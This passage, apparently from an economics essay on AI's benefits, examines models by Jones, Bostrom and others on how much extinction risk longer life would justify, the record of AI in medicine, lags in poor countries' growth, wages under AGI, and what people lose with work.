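Nearly all of the increase comes from longer life. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". In his model, a person who faces a 1% yearly risk of dying from illness and a 1% yearly risk of dying with everyone else has a 2% yearly risk of dying. Cutting one risk can directly offset the other, whereas the utility from extra consumption has a ceiling.

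Halving the death rate is a much bigger change in the model than it would be in reality. Jones assumes that people face the same risk of death at every age, so a 1% rate means a life expectancy of 100 years and a 0.5% rate means 200. Real death rates double about every eight years in adulthood, so halving them at every age would give each adult the risk of someone eight years younger and add about eight years of life. If AI raised life expectancy in the model from 100 to 108 years, the cutoff with 10% growth and γ = 2 would be about 8.5% instead of 29%. That is still well above 4.9%, but the 29% cutoff requires medicine to slow aging.

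A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, makes the planner more cautious when AI brings only growth, but leads her to accept far more risk when AI also brings medical gains. When Jones lowered the rate and assumed that AI would bring infinite consumption and halve mortality, the cutoff rose from 30% to 91% with γ = 2 and from 27% to 91% with γ = 3.

The jump comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The total value of the future is roughly the utility of a year divided by the discount rate, which includes the death rate. In this example the discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so halving mortality makes the future about eleven times as valuable. The model also holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. To show that the result doesn't depend on this assumption, Jones gives a second example with a fixed number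 of births each year and no discounting. There, doubling life expectancy justifies at most a 50% risk. That is still very high, but it suggests that the 91% figure deserves little weight.

### What curing one disease would add

The eight-year rule also shows why curing a single disease adds fewer years than people usually expect. The American Cancer Society projects that cancer will kill about 626,000 Americans in 2026, a figure cited by Shimabukuro (2026) in a review of AI's medical record written with help from ChatGPT. That is about a fifth of all deaths. If death rates fell by a fifth at every age, everyone would have the risk of a person about two and a half years younger. American government life tables for 1999 to 2001 give a similar answer, about three years. The gain is small because most people saved from cancer would be old enough to die of something else before long.

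For someone with 40 years left and γ = 2, doubling consumption for life is worth about as much as 3.3 extra years. The three years gained from a cure for cancer would therefore be worth nearly as much as doubling her income, even without counting the pain and fear the cure would prevent. However, the added years would come late in life, when many people are in poor health.

Cures are also worth more together than separately. If two diseases each cause a fifth of deaths, the eight-year rule implies that curing either one adds 2.6 years of life, but curing both adds 5.9, because people saved from one no longer die of the other. In *Study* (2006), a United Press International report on their work, Murphy and Topel likewise noted that longer lives make people willing to pay more for further improvements. An AI that sped up all of medicine at once would therefore do more good than adding up the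 separate value of each cure would suggest.

### Amodei's forecast

*Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known forecast of this kind of progress. Amodei thought "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as early as 2026. In the five to ten years after it arrives, he expects biologists to make progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years.

Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing or mRNA vaccines, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and they could often have made them much earlier. Researchers knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. If a shortage of talent is the limit, a huge supply of artificial talent could raise the rate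 of discovery at least tenfold. He doesn't expect a hundredfold rise, because experiments on cells and animals take time and some must wait for the results of others.

Clinical trials are an obvious bottleneck, but Amodei thinks they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any effect. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

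He then lists what the compressed century might bring:

- prevention or treatment for nearly all infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in cancer cases and deaths
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease and most genetic diseases
- a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years

Amodei says that he used no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong on the details. Some of his predictions go beyond a century of ordinary progress. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century, and the 95% cut he describes would take nearly 150 years.

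The lifespan forecast is the boldest. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from saving children, who each gained decades of life, and rich countries can't repeat it. By the eight-year rule, adding another 70 years would mean halving death rates about nine times, to around one five-hundredth of today's. Slowing aging would be more effective. If the risk of death doubled every 16 years after age 30 instead of every eight, people would live about 35 years longer. Amodei accepts that the twentieth century's methods won't work again and points to drugs that lengthen rats' lives by 25 to 50%, though rats often respond to drugs that do nothing for people.

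Demographers are more doubtful. Shimabukuro cites a 2024 study in which Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the world's longest-lived populations. They judged radical life extension implausible this century unless scientists find a way to slow aging, which Amodei expects AI to help them do.

### What AI has done for patients so far

Shimabukuro concludes that medical research is speeding up but that the advances Amodei listed are not on course to arrive between 2028 and 2033. Those dates are too early, since Amodei's aggressive timeline ran from 2031 to 2036. Work on the drugs now in trials also began with much older AI tools, so the record since 2024 can show that AI is useful in medicine but gives little evidence of what far better systems could do.

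Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the furthest along of the new treatments. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein it targets and to design the molecule. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out about 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 milliliters less. The result is encouraging, but with so few patients it is far from proof that the drug helps people live longer.

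Cambridge University and the company DIOSynVax used computer simulations to design a vaccine's active ingredient against a family of coronaviruses, then tested the vaccine on 39 healthy volunteers. The volunteers' immune systems responded to several of the viruses, including bat viruses that have not yet infected people. The trial did not test whether the vaccine prevents disease.

In another Cambridge study, researchers used AI to reanalyze a finished Alzheimer's trial and found a group of early-stage patients whose mental decline the drug had slowed by 46%. Choosing patients this way could make future trials smaller and faster, but a new trial would have to confirm the benefit.

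A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, and usually only one radiologist read the lower-risk scans, while two read every scan in the comparison group. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read with AI.

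Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that women are better off, because some of those cancers would never have caused harm. A better sign is the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often aggressive ones that screening missed. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than two women in a thousand had such a cancer in either group, so even a trial of this size could easily produce a 12% gap by chance. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI saves radiologists time without making screening worse, but it will take longer to find out whether AI also saves lives.

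### Bostrom's case for going ahead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has in mind far larger benefits than these. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

His basic calculation takes two numbers. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that risk forever would live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years. If superintelligence could rejuvenate everyone to that level but might kill everyone at launch with probability x, launching it raises life expectancy when

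(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

Bostrom also lets life get better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life became twice as good, the cutoff would rise only slightly, from 97% to 98.6%, but in the 20-year case it would rise much more, from 33% to 67%.

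These cutoffs assume that people must launch now or never, but they could wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom mostly studies how long they should wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. At first, waiting a year removes about 5 points of risk, while roughly 2.5% of people die. Once the risk is down to about 19%, another year removes only about 2 points, which is about the same as the loss from deaths that year, so it is time to launch. The table applies his formulas to this example, adding one assumption at a time.

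| Assumptions | Cutoff if now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Plus discounting the future by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

The last row assumes that people value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Bostrom applies the CRRA formula to years of life, taking γ = 0.26 from studies in health economics. The change makes waiting more attractive but doesn't overturn the argument. By Ord's rule, a 61% cutoff means that success would make the rest of a person's life about two and a half times as good. In Jones's model with γ = 2, unlimited consumption makes it only a sixth better.

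Bostrom's γ of 0.26 deserves more doubt than he gives it. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Someone with that γ would also refuse, but would accept a 40% chance of death for the same doubling, which most people would surely turn down too. For someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of death, the now-or-never cutoff in the last row falls from 61% to about 18%.

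Bostrom disputes the view that years beyond about seventy add little. He argues that rejuvenation would change the illness and loneliness that old age now often brings, and that old people value their lives more than others assume. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

Bostrom also models what happens after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the real system. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, since nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could last forever or push development toward less careful countries.

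### People not yet born

Bostrom's calculations count only people alive today, as he makes clear. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk, objects in his response, *Full speed ahead!*, that this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy, and that many people care about future generations. Much of Bostrom's own earlier work stressed those generations. In 2003 he argued that, if they count, even very long delays could be worthwhile as long as they made extinction less likely.

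Even a modest concern for future generations greatly lowers the cutoff. If they together matter ten times as much as everyone now alive, and their lives will be equally good whether AI comes now or later, the 61% cutoff drops to about 12%. At a hundred times as much, it drops to about 1.5%.

Bostrom's model also treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of half of humanity, because each person faces the same risk either way. Jones makes the same assumption but acknowledges that many people would think extinction worse. They have good reason to, because the surviving half could rebuild.

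Haggstrom adds that people care about more than their own well-being, and that an ordinary person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of extinction in return for a very long life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. These are strong objections to using the cutoffs to decide when to launch, but weaker objections to using them to measure the benefit, because living several times as long in good health would be an enormous gain to the people who got it, whatever risk others think they should take for it.

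### Longer life without superintelligence

The gain from superintelligence also depends on what medicine would achieve without it. In his basic comparison, Bostrom assumes that people without superintelligence would keep dying at today's rate. If ordinary research, or AI tools well short of superintelligence, doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the now-or-never cutoff with 3% discounting would fall from 44% to 28%.

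Bostrom accepts that such progress would justify longer delays. If people became confident that deaths from aging would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive would live to benefit from it. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and he doubts that AI short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since treatments would still need trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Nobody yet knows whether slowing human aging requires superintelligence or only good AI tools and a few decades of research. If the tools are enough, people could gain most of the extra years of life without taking the larger risk of building superintelligence.

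## 2025 and 2026: who receives the gains, and what happens to work and purpose

The estimates of AI's benefits so far mostly describe an average person in a rich country. The total gain also depends on who gets the benefits, because money does far more for poor people than for rich ones. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), so if γ = 1, an extra dollar adds 40 times as much welfare for someone who consumes $1,000 a year as for someone who consumes $40,000, the American average. If γ = 2, it adds 1,600 times as much.

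These ratios are exact only for very small amounts. For a gift of $1,000, which would double the poorer person's consumption, the ratio is about 28 if γ = 1 and 820 if γ = 2.

The faster marginal utility falls, the less the rich can gain from AI and the more it matters whether poor people share the gains. Average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about $4,200. If γ = 1, raising someone from $4,200 to $40,000 adds as much utility as raising the average American to about $380,000. If γ = 2, it adds 8.5 times as much utility as giving the average American unlimited consumption. The γ = 2 result is less reliable because the formula breaks down at such low incomes.

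### Poor countries may gain late

In *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries in the same way the Industrial Revolution did. In 1800, Mali's GDP per person was about a fifth of Britain's. It is now about a twenty-fifth, because the Industrial Revolution raised incomes in Britain long before it did much for Mali.

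Its model treats an economy as a long list of tasks. Machines do a share f of them and people do the rest:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. As f rises, the number of workers limits output less, so growth speeds up. In the central scenario, machines take over all the remaining tasks in the leading economies, including China, over 15 years, following an S-shaped curve. Growth there rises from 2% to 18% a year.

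Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later. AI is better at office work than at physical work, and office work makes up a larger share of what rich countries produce. Poor countries also pay more to borrow for machines and often lack reliable electricity. Low wages also make automation less worthwhile. In the foundation's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but loses $48,000 a year if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi.

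Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, the technical note to the model, turns these disadvantages into a number of years:

lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines cost ten times as much relative to labor in the poorer country as in the richer one, and their cost halves every three years, the lag is about ten years, the time needed for 3.3 halvings.

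History suggests a similar figure. Diego Comin and Marti Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that the internet and personal computers reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and cellphones about eight years after. But non-Western countries then used new technologies only about half as intensively as Western ones, and that gap has grown over time. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* finds that people in rich countries already use Anthropic's Claude far more than people in poor ones, so AI seems to be following the same pattern and ten years may be too short.

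Coefficient Giving calls the period in which the gap widens the "detachment window". It lasts 25 years, 15 for the leaders to speed up and ten more for the followers to finish doing the same. To measure what the lag costs, the model compares two paths for the same poor countries, one with the lag and one without. AI eventually adds 16 percentage points a year to growth, so by the end of the window

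income without the lag / income with the lag = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 5

In this scenario, the model's equations imply that average income in poor countries would rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 over the 25 years despite the lag. It would reach about $8,000 without AI and $108,000 if AI arrived everywhere at once. With logarithmic utility, people in poor countries would lose more welfare to the lag in the final year than they gained from AI.

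Latham-Proença puts the total cost of the lag at the equivalent of 1.86 billion lives, and the benefit of shortening it by one year at 115 million lives. The conversion into lives is generous because it values a year of healthy life at two years of income. Jones's formula with γ = 1 values it at nearly four for someone with an income of $4,200, which would roughly halve the number of lives. The total also varies a lot with the assumptions.

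| Assumption changed | Central value | New value | Cost of the lag (central case = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 10 years | 5 years | 60 |
| Lag | 10 years | 20 years | 123 |
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over | 100% | 50% | 37 |
| Growth under full automation | 18% | 10% | 52 |
| Length of the leaders' acceleration | 15 years | 30 years | 40 |

The 18% comes from scenarios by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which an economy invests 56% of its output, far more than any rich country does now. To reach 18% at an ordinary investment rate of 25%, each dollar of machines would have to produce 92 cents of output a year, more than twice what Jones and Tonetti assume for American capital today.

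Coefficient Giving concedes that its conclusion depends on robots doing most physical work. If AI automated only office work, poor countries, which have many young workers, could benefit by selling rich countries more of the physical goods they need, but the model leaves out trade. It also assumes that poor countries eventually get the whole boost, which may be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that much of the world still hasn't fully adopted electricity, and that poor countries have usually caught up by using low wages to sell manufactured goods abroad, a route that AI could close off.

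The gap between rich and poor countries would shrink later if AI's boost to growth faded, because poor countries would still be receiving the boost after the leaders had slowed down. It would also shrink if poor countries grew faster than rich ones afterwards, which Coefficient Giving thinks would require ideas they could copy for free instead of machines they had to buy. This suggests that medicine might spread sooner than automation, since using a new drug requires people or governments able to pay for it, but no local robots.

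### Wages when computers can do every job

Within rich countries, the distribution of gains depends heavily on wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do every kind of work, and assumes that computing power is scarce but keeps growing. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which the economy needs to keep growing, from accessory work, such as fine dining and live performance. In the model, computers eventually take over all the bottleneck work, so human labor no longer limits growth and output grows as fast as computing power.

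People still have jobs, because each worker frees some computing power for other uses. But nobody pays a worker more than it would cost computers to do the same work:

highest wage = computing power needed to do the job × value of a unit of computing power

Both terms settle at fixed levels, so wages stop growing while the economy carries on. Labor's share of income is at most

H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing power needed to replace all human work and Q is the power of all the computers. As Q grows, the share falls toward zero.

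By Restrepo's figures, this could take a while. He puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, so eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If computing power doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to catch up, and at that point labor could still receive up to half of all income. But AI might need much less computing than a brain to do the same job, in which case labor's share would fall much sooner.

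Restrepo also finds that total wages end up higher than they were before AGI. Otherwise, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to and raise total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient. But he compares them with wages in an economy that has no computing power and produces everything with labor. Real workers also need land, energy and machines, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if AI competes with them for something in limited supply. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are.

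Even if total wages rose, some workers would earn less. When AI learns tasks one at a time and there is plenty of computing power, a worker's pay can drop suddenly once AI can do the last of her tasks. Others temporarily earn a premium only because their work happened to be harder to automate.

The lean period could also last longer than a career. Stevenson cites the "Engels' pause" in Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per person rose but real wages barely increased. A typical person born at the start of the pause had stopped working before the new technology raised pay for people like her.

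### Rising output, falling welfare

Suppose 90 workers consume $40,000 each and ten owners of capital consume $240,000 each. AI then doubles the economy's output but cuts the workers' share of it from 60% to 10%. Each worker now consumes about $13,000 and each owner about $1.1 million. If γ = 1, average utility falls as much as it would have if everyone's consumption had dropped by 57%, even though average consumption has doubled.

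Here output and welfare move in opposite directions, as Imas says they can. He has also modeled how lost wages could shrink output. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. When labor's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, spending falls so much that GDP drops by nearly half, although the machines could produce far more than before. But he doubts this would happen, because owners would have to run out of things to buy. If people kept inventing products as good as those in Trammell's examples, owners would keep spending. They could also invest what they saved, and governments would probably act before the economy shrank.

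In the example with 90 workers, bringing each of them back to $40,000 would take a fifth of the new output, and the owners would still have three and a half times as much as before. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) argues that fast growth makes it much easier to compensate workers. If output grew by 10% a year for ten years, labor's share could fall from 60% to 28% and workers would still earn as much in total as they would with 2% growth and an unchanged share. If output grew by only 3% a year, labor's share could fall no further than 54% for the same to hold. Workers are therefore most at risk if AI replaces many of them without raising growth much.

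Imas's preferred remedy is a public fund that owns a share of the country's capital and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with its oil money. In the same example, a fund that owned about a quarter of the capital would restore the workers' $40,000 by paying everyone an equal dividend. He would not let people sell their stakes, because some would otherwise end up with neither wages nor capital. Restrepo suggests a similar idea, treating computing power as a partly public resource, like land.

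Imas thinks a fund would discourage investment less than a tax on AI companies would. That depends on how the fund gets its stakes. The government would have to raise money to buy them, and taking them without payment would discourage investors much as a tax does. An American fund would also pay Americans, so it would not narrow the gap with Mali.

### Income, happiness and purpose

Even with a secure income, people might be worse off if they lost other things that work had given them. Stevenson argues that higher incomes from AI would make people more satisfied with their lives if the gains were widely shared, but that money does little for their sense of purpose. In Gallup polls from 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. A country's average income had little to do with whether people there had felt proud or bored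 the day before.

In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu is surprised that people in richer countries report a weaker sense of purpose. She suggests that something in those countries must be reducing people's sense of meaning, but notes that the result is only a correlation. Stevenson reports that the correlation disappears once researchers account for religion, which is stronger in poor countries. The polls therefore don't show that growth reduces people's sense of purpose, but they also give no reason to expect growth to increase it. In a Japanese government survey, people with higher incomes reported slightly more *ikigai*, the sense that life is worth living, but volunteering and community life mattered much more.

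Marinescu thinks that replacing people's pay would be easier than replacing the other things they get from jobs. She takes two of her worries from the philosopher John Danaher. If machines did everything that mattered, people might lose the feeling that their actions achieved anything and have fewer chances to do something of value for others.

### What people lose with a job

The evidence on job loss is stronger than the evidence on purpose, because researchers have followed the same people before and after they lost their jobs. According to *Unemployment*, a chapter in a textbook on wellbeing, unemployment lowers Germans' life satisfaction by about one point on a 0 to 10 scale, on top of the effect of lost income. That is roughly as much as losing a husband or wife, and people were still as unhappy after four years without work. Workers whose companies had closed lost about 0.8 points,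 so the drop can't be due only to unhappy people being more likely to lose their jobs.

The chapter reports that unemployment typically reduces wellbeing about twice as much through its other effects as through lost income. *New measures of the costs of unemployment*, which uses surveys of 3.3 million Americans, finds that the other effects are several times as large as the effect of lost income.

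If a doubling of income adds half a point to life satisfaction and losing a job to AI lowers it by one point, someone who lost her job would need four times her old income to be as satisfied as before. If growth raised everyone's income at the same rate, this would take about 15 years at 10% a year and about 70 years at 2%.

People differ widely around this average. IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness* reports that nearly half of Germans who had just become unemployed were no less satisfied than before. Some people probably value their work mainly for the pay. In the model in *What is Work For?* (2026), replacing lost income fully compensates these people, but payments can't make up for what others lose if they value the work itself, the company or the status.

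*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh that tested whether money could replace work. The 745 participants received weekly cash, paid work of the same value, or neither. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash did, and 66% of those with work were willing to continue for a while without pay. People in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill their days, though, so the result may be a poor guide to how a retired teacher in Ohio would feel.

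### If most people stopped working

The unemployed people in these studies lived among people with jobs. If AI ended most paid work, being without a job would no longer be unusual or shameful, so it might hurt less.

There is some evidence that unemployment hurts partly because people are expected to work. IZA World of Labor describes a study in which unemployed Germans became much more satisfied when they retired, although little else in their lives had changed. They still had no job, but people no longer expected them to have one. In Switzerland, unemployment hurt people more in towns whose referendum votes on employment showed a stronger work ethic.

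However, being jobless seems to hurt only slightly less when many people nearby are jobless too. *Unemployment* reports that the pain is 6% smaller where a tenth of the local workforce is unemployed than where nobody is. If that trend continued in a straight line, the pain would be 60% smaller where everyone was jobless, but no survey covers such a place.

Perhaps the closest case of a community losing its work but keeping an income is Marienthal, an Austrian town whose factory closed around 1930. Most of its people became unemployed at the same time and received fairly generous benefits, yet they grew despondent and the town's social life fell apart. But they were also living through the Great Depression and had little reason to think things would improve. People with a permanent share of a booming economy might feel very different.

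Joblessness hurts partly because of stigma, which would probably fade if few people worked, and partly because people lose structure and purpose, which they might not regain automatically. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of the evidence, lists status, purpose and daily structure among the benefits of a job, and links retirement to declining mental abilities. It also says that volunteering can provide many of the same benefits, so people might not need paid work to get them. They would still need something to do and other people who valued it.

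### Free time and better jobs

The evidence on job loss covers little of what people gain when they choose to work less. Pissarides and Bughin (2019) estimate that people took about a third of the last century's productivity gains as shorter working hours, and that in some rich countries the working week nearly halved. Growth also improved the work itself. Stevenson points out that fewer people now do exhausting or dull jobs just to survive, and more do jobs that interest them. Free time and more pleasant work are among the main benefits of growth, but GDP doesn't measure either.

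People might therefore benefit from AI mostly through shorter hours, as Keynes hoped. Marginal Revolution argues that if growth is fast, a country could in many scenarios halve the working week and still pay more per hour than workers would have earned without AI. People could then keep much of what a job gives them besides money, since nothing suggests that this takes forty hours a week. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* also suggests guaranteeing jobs with much shorter hours. This would be harder if AI took over whole jobs instead of parts of them, because employers would have less work to share out.

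Time saved by technology doesn't automatically become free time. Stevenson describes how washing machines and vacuum cleaners at first raised expectations of how clean a house should be. In 1965, American mothers spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers combined do now. Many felt the work had become pointless, and by the end of the century the share of women in paid work or looking for it had risen from under a third to 60%.

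Stevenson expects AI to intensify office work at first in the same way. But people replaced by AI, unlike the women who gave up housework, might not have paid jobs to go to. She would like society to give more recognition to roles such as caring, coaching and volunteering. Marinescu points out that women's satisfaction with their lives fell as their economic position improved. She thinks this may be because people began to expect them to succeed both at work and at home. Free time and money might likewise disappoint people if society still judged them by their jobs.

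### A broader measure of value

Keyun Ruan, of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, argues that economists should stop treating output or consumption as the final measure of progress. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan defines the value of a technology or institution as how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. This includes health, relationships, meaning and control over one's own life, as well as money. Ruan also counts who benefits and the state of the environment.

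Ruan compares two firms that use identical AI to halve the labor needed for each unit of output. One dismisses workers, monitors the rest and pays the gains to shareholders. The other shortens the working day, shares profits and helps people train for new work. The two firms' profits and productivity look similar, but the second ranks well ahead under Ruan's theory.

Ruan also claims that, below certain minimum standards, gains of one kind can't make up for losses of another, so better entertainment couldn't justify damage to people's health. Ruan further argues that when AI shapes what people want, the amount they will pay for a product becomes weaker evidence that it does them good. Many TikTok users would pay to see the app disappear, which suggests that this is already a problem.

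The theory's main weakness is that it can't yet be used to measure the size of a gain. Ruan deliberately gives no formula and leaves the weights and minimum standards to public debate, so two governments could apply the theory to the same AI policy and reach opposite conclusions. Conventional estimates also depend on judgments, such as the choice of γ, but anyone can change γ and see how the estimate changes.

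Economists can also measure more aspects of life, as Jones and Klenow did when they compared France and the United States. A sense of purpose would be harder to include, because economists have little evidence of how much consumption people would give up for more of it.
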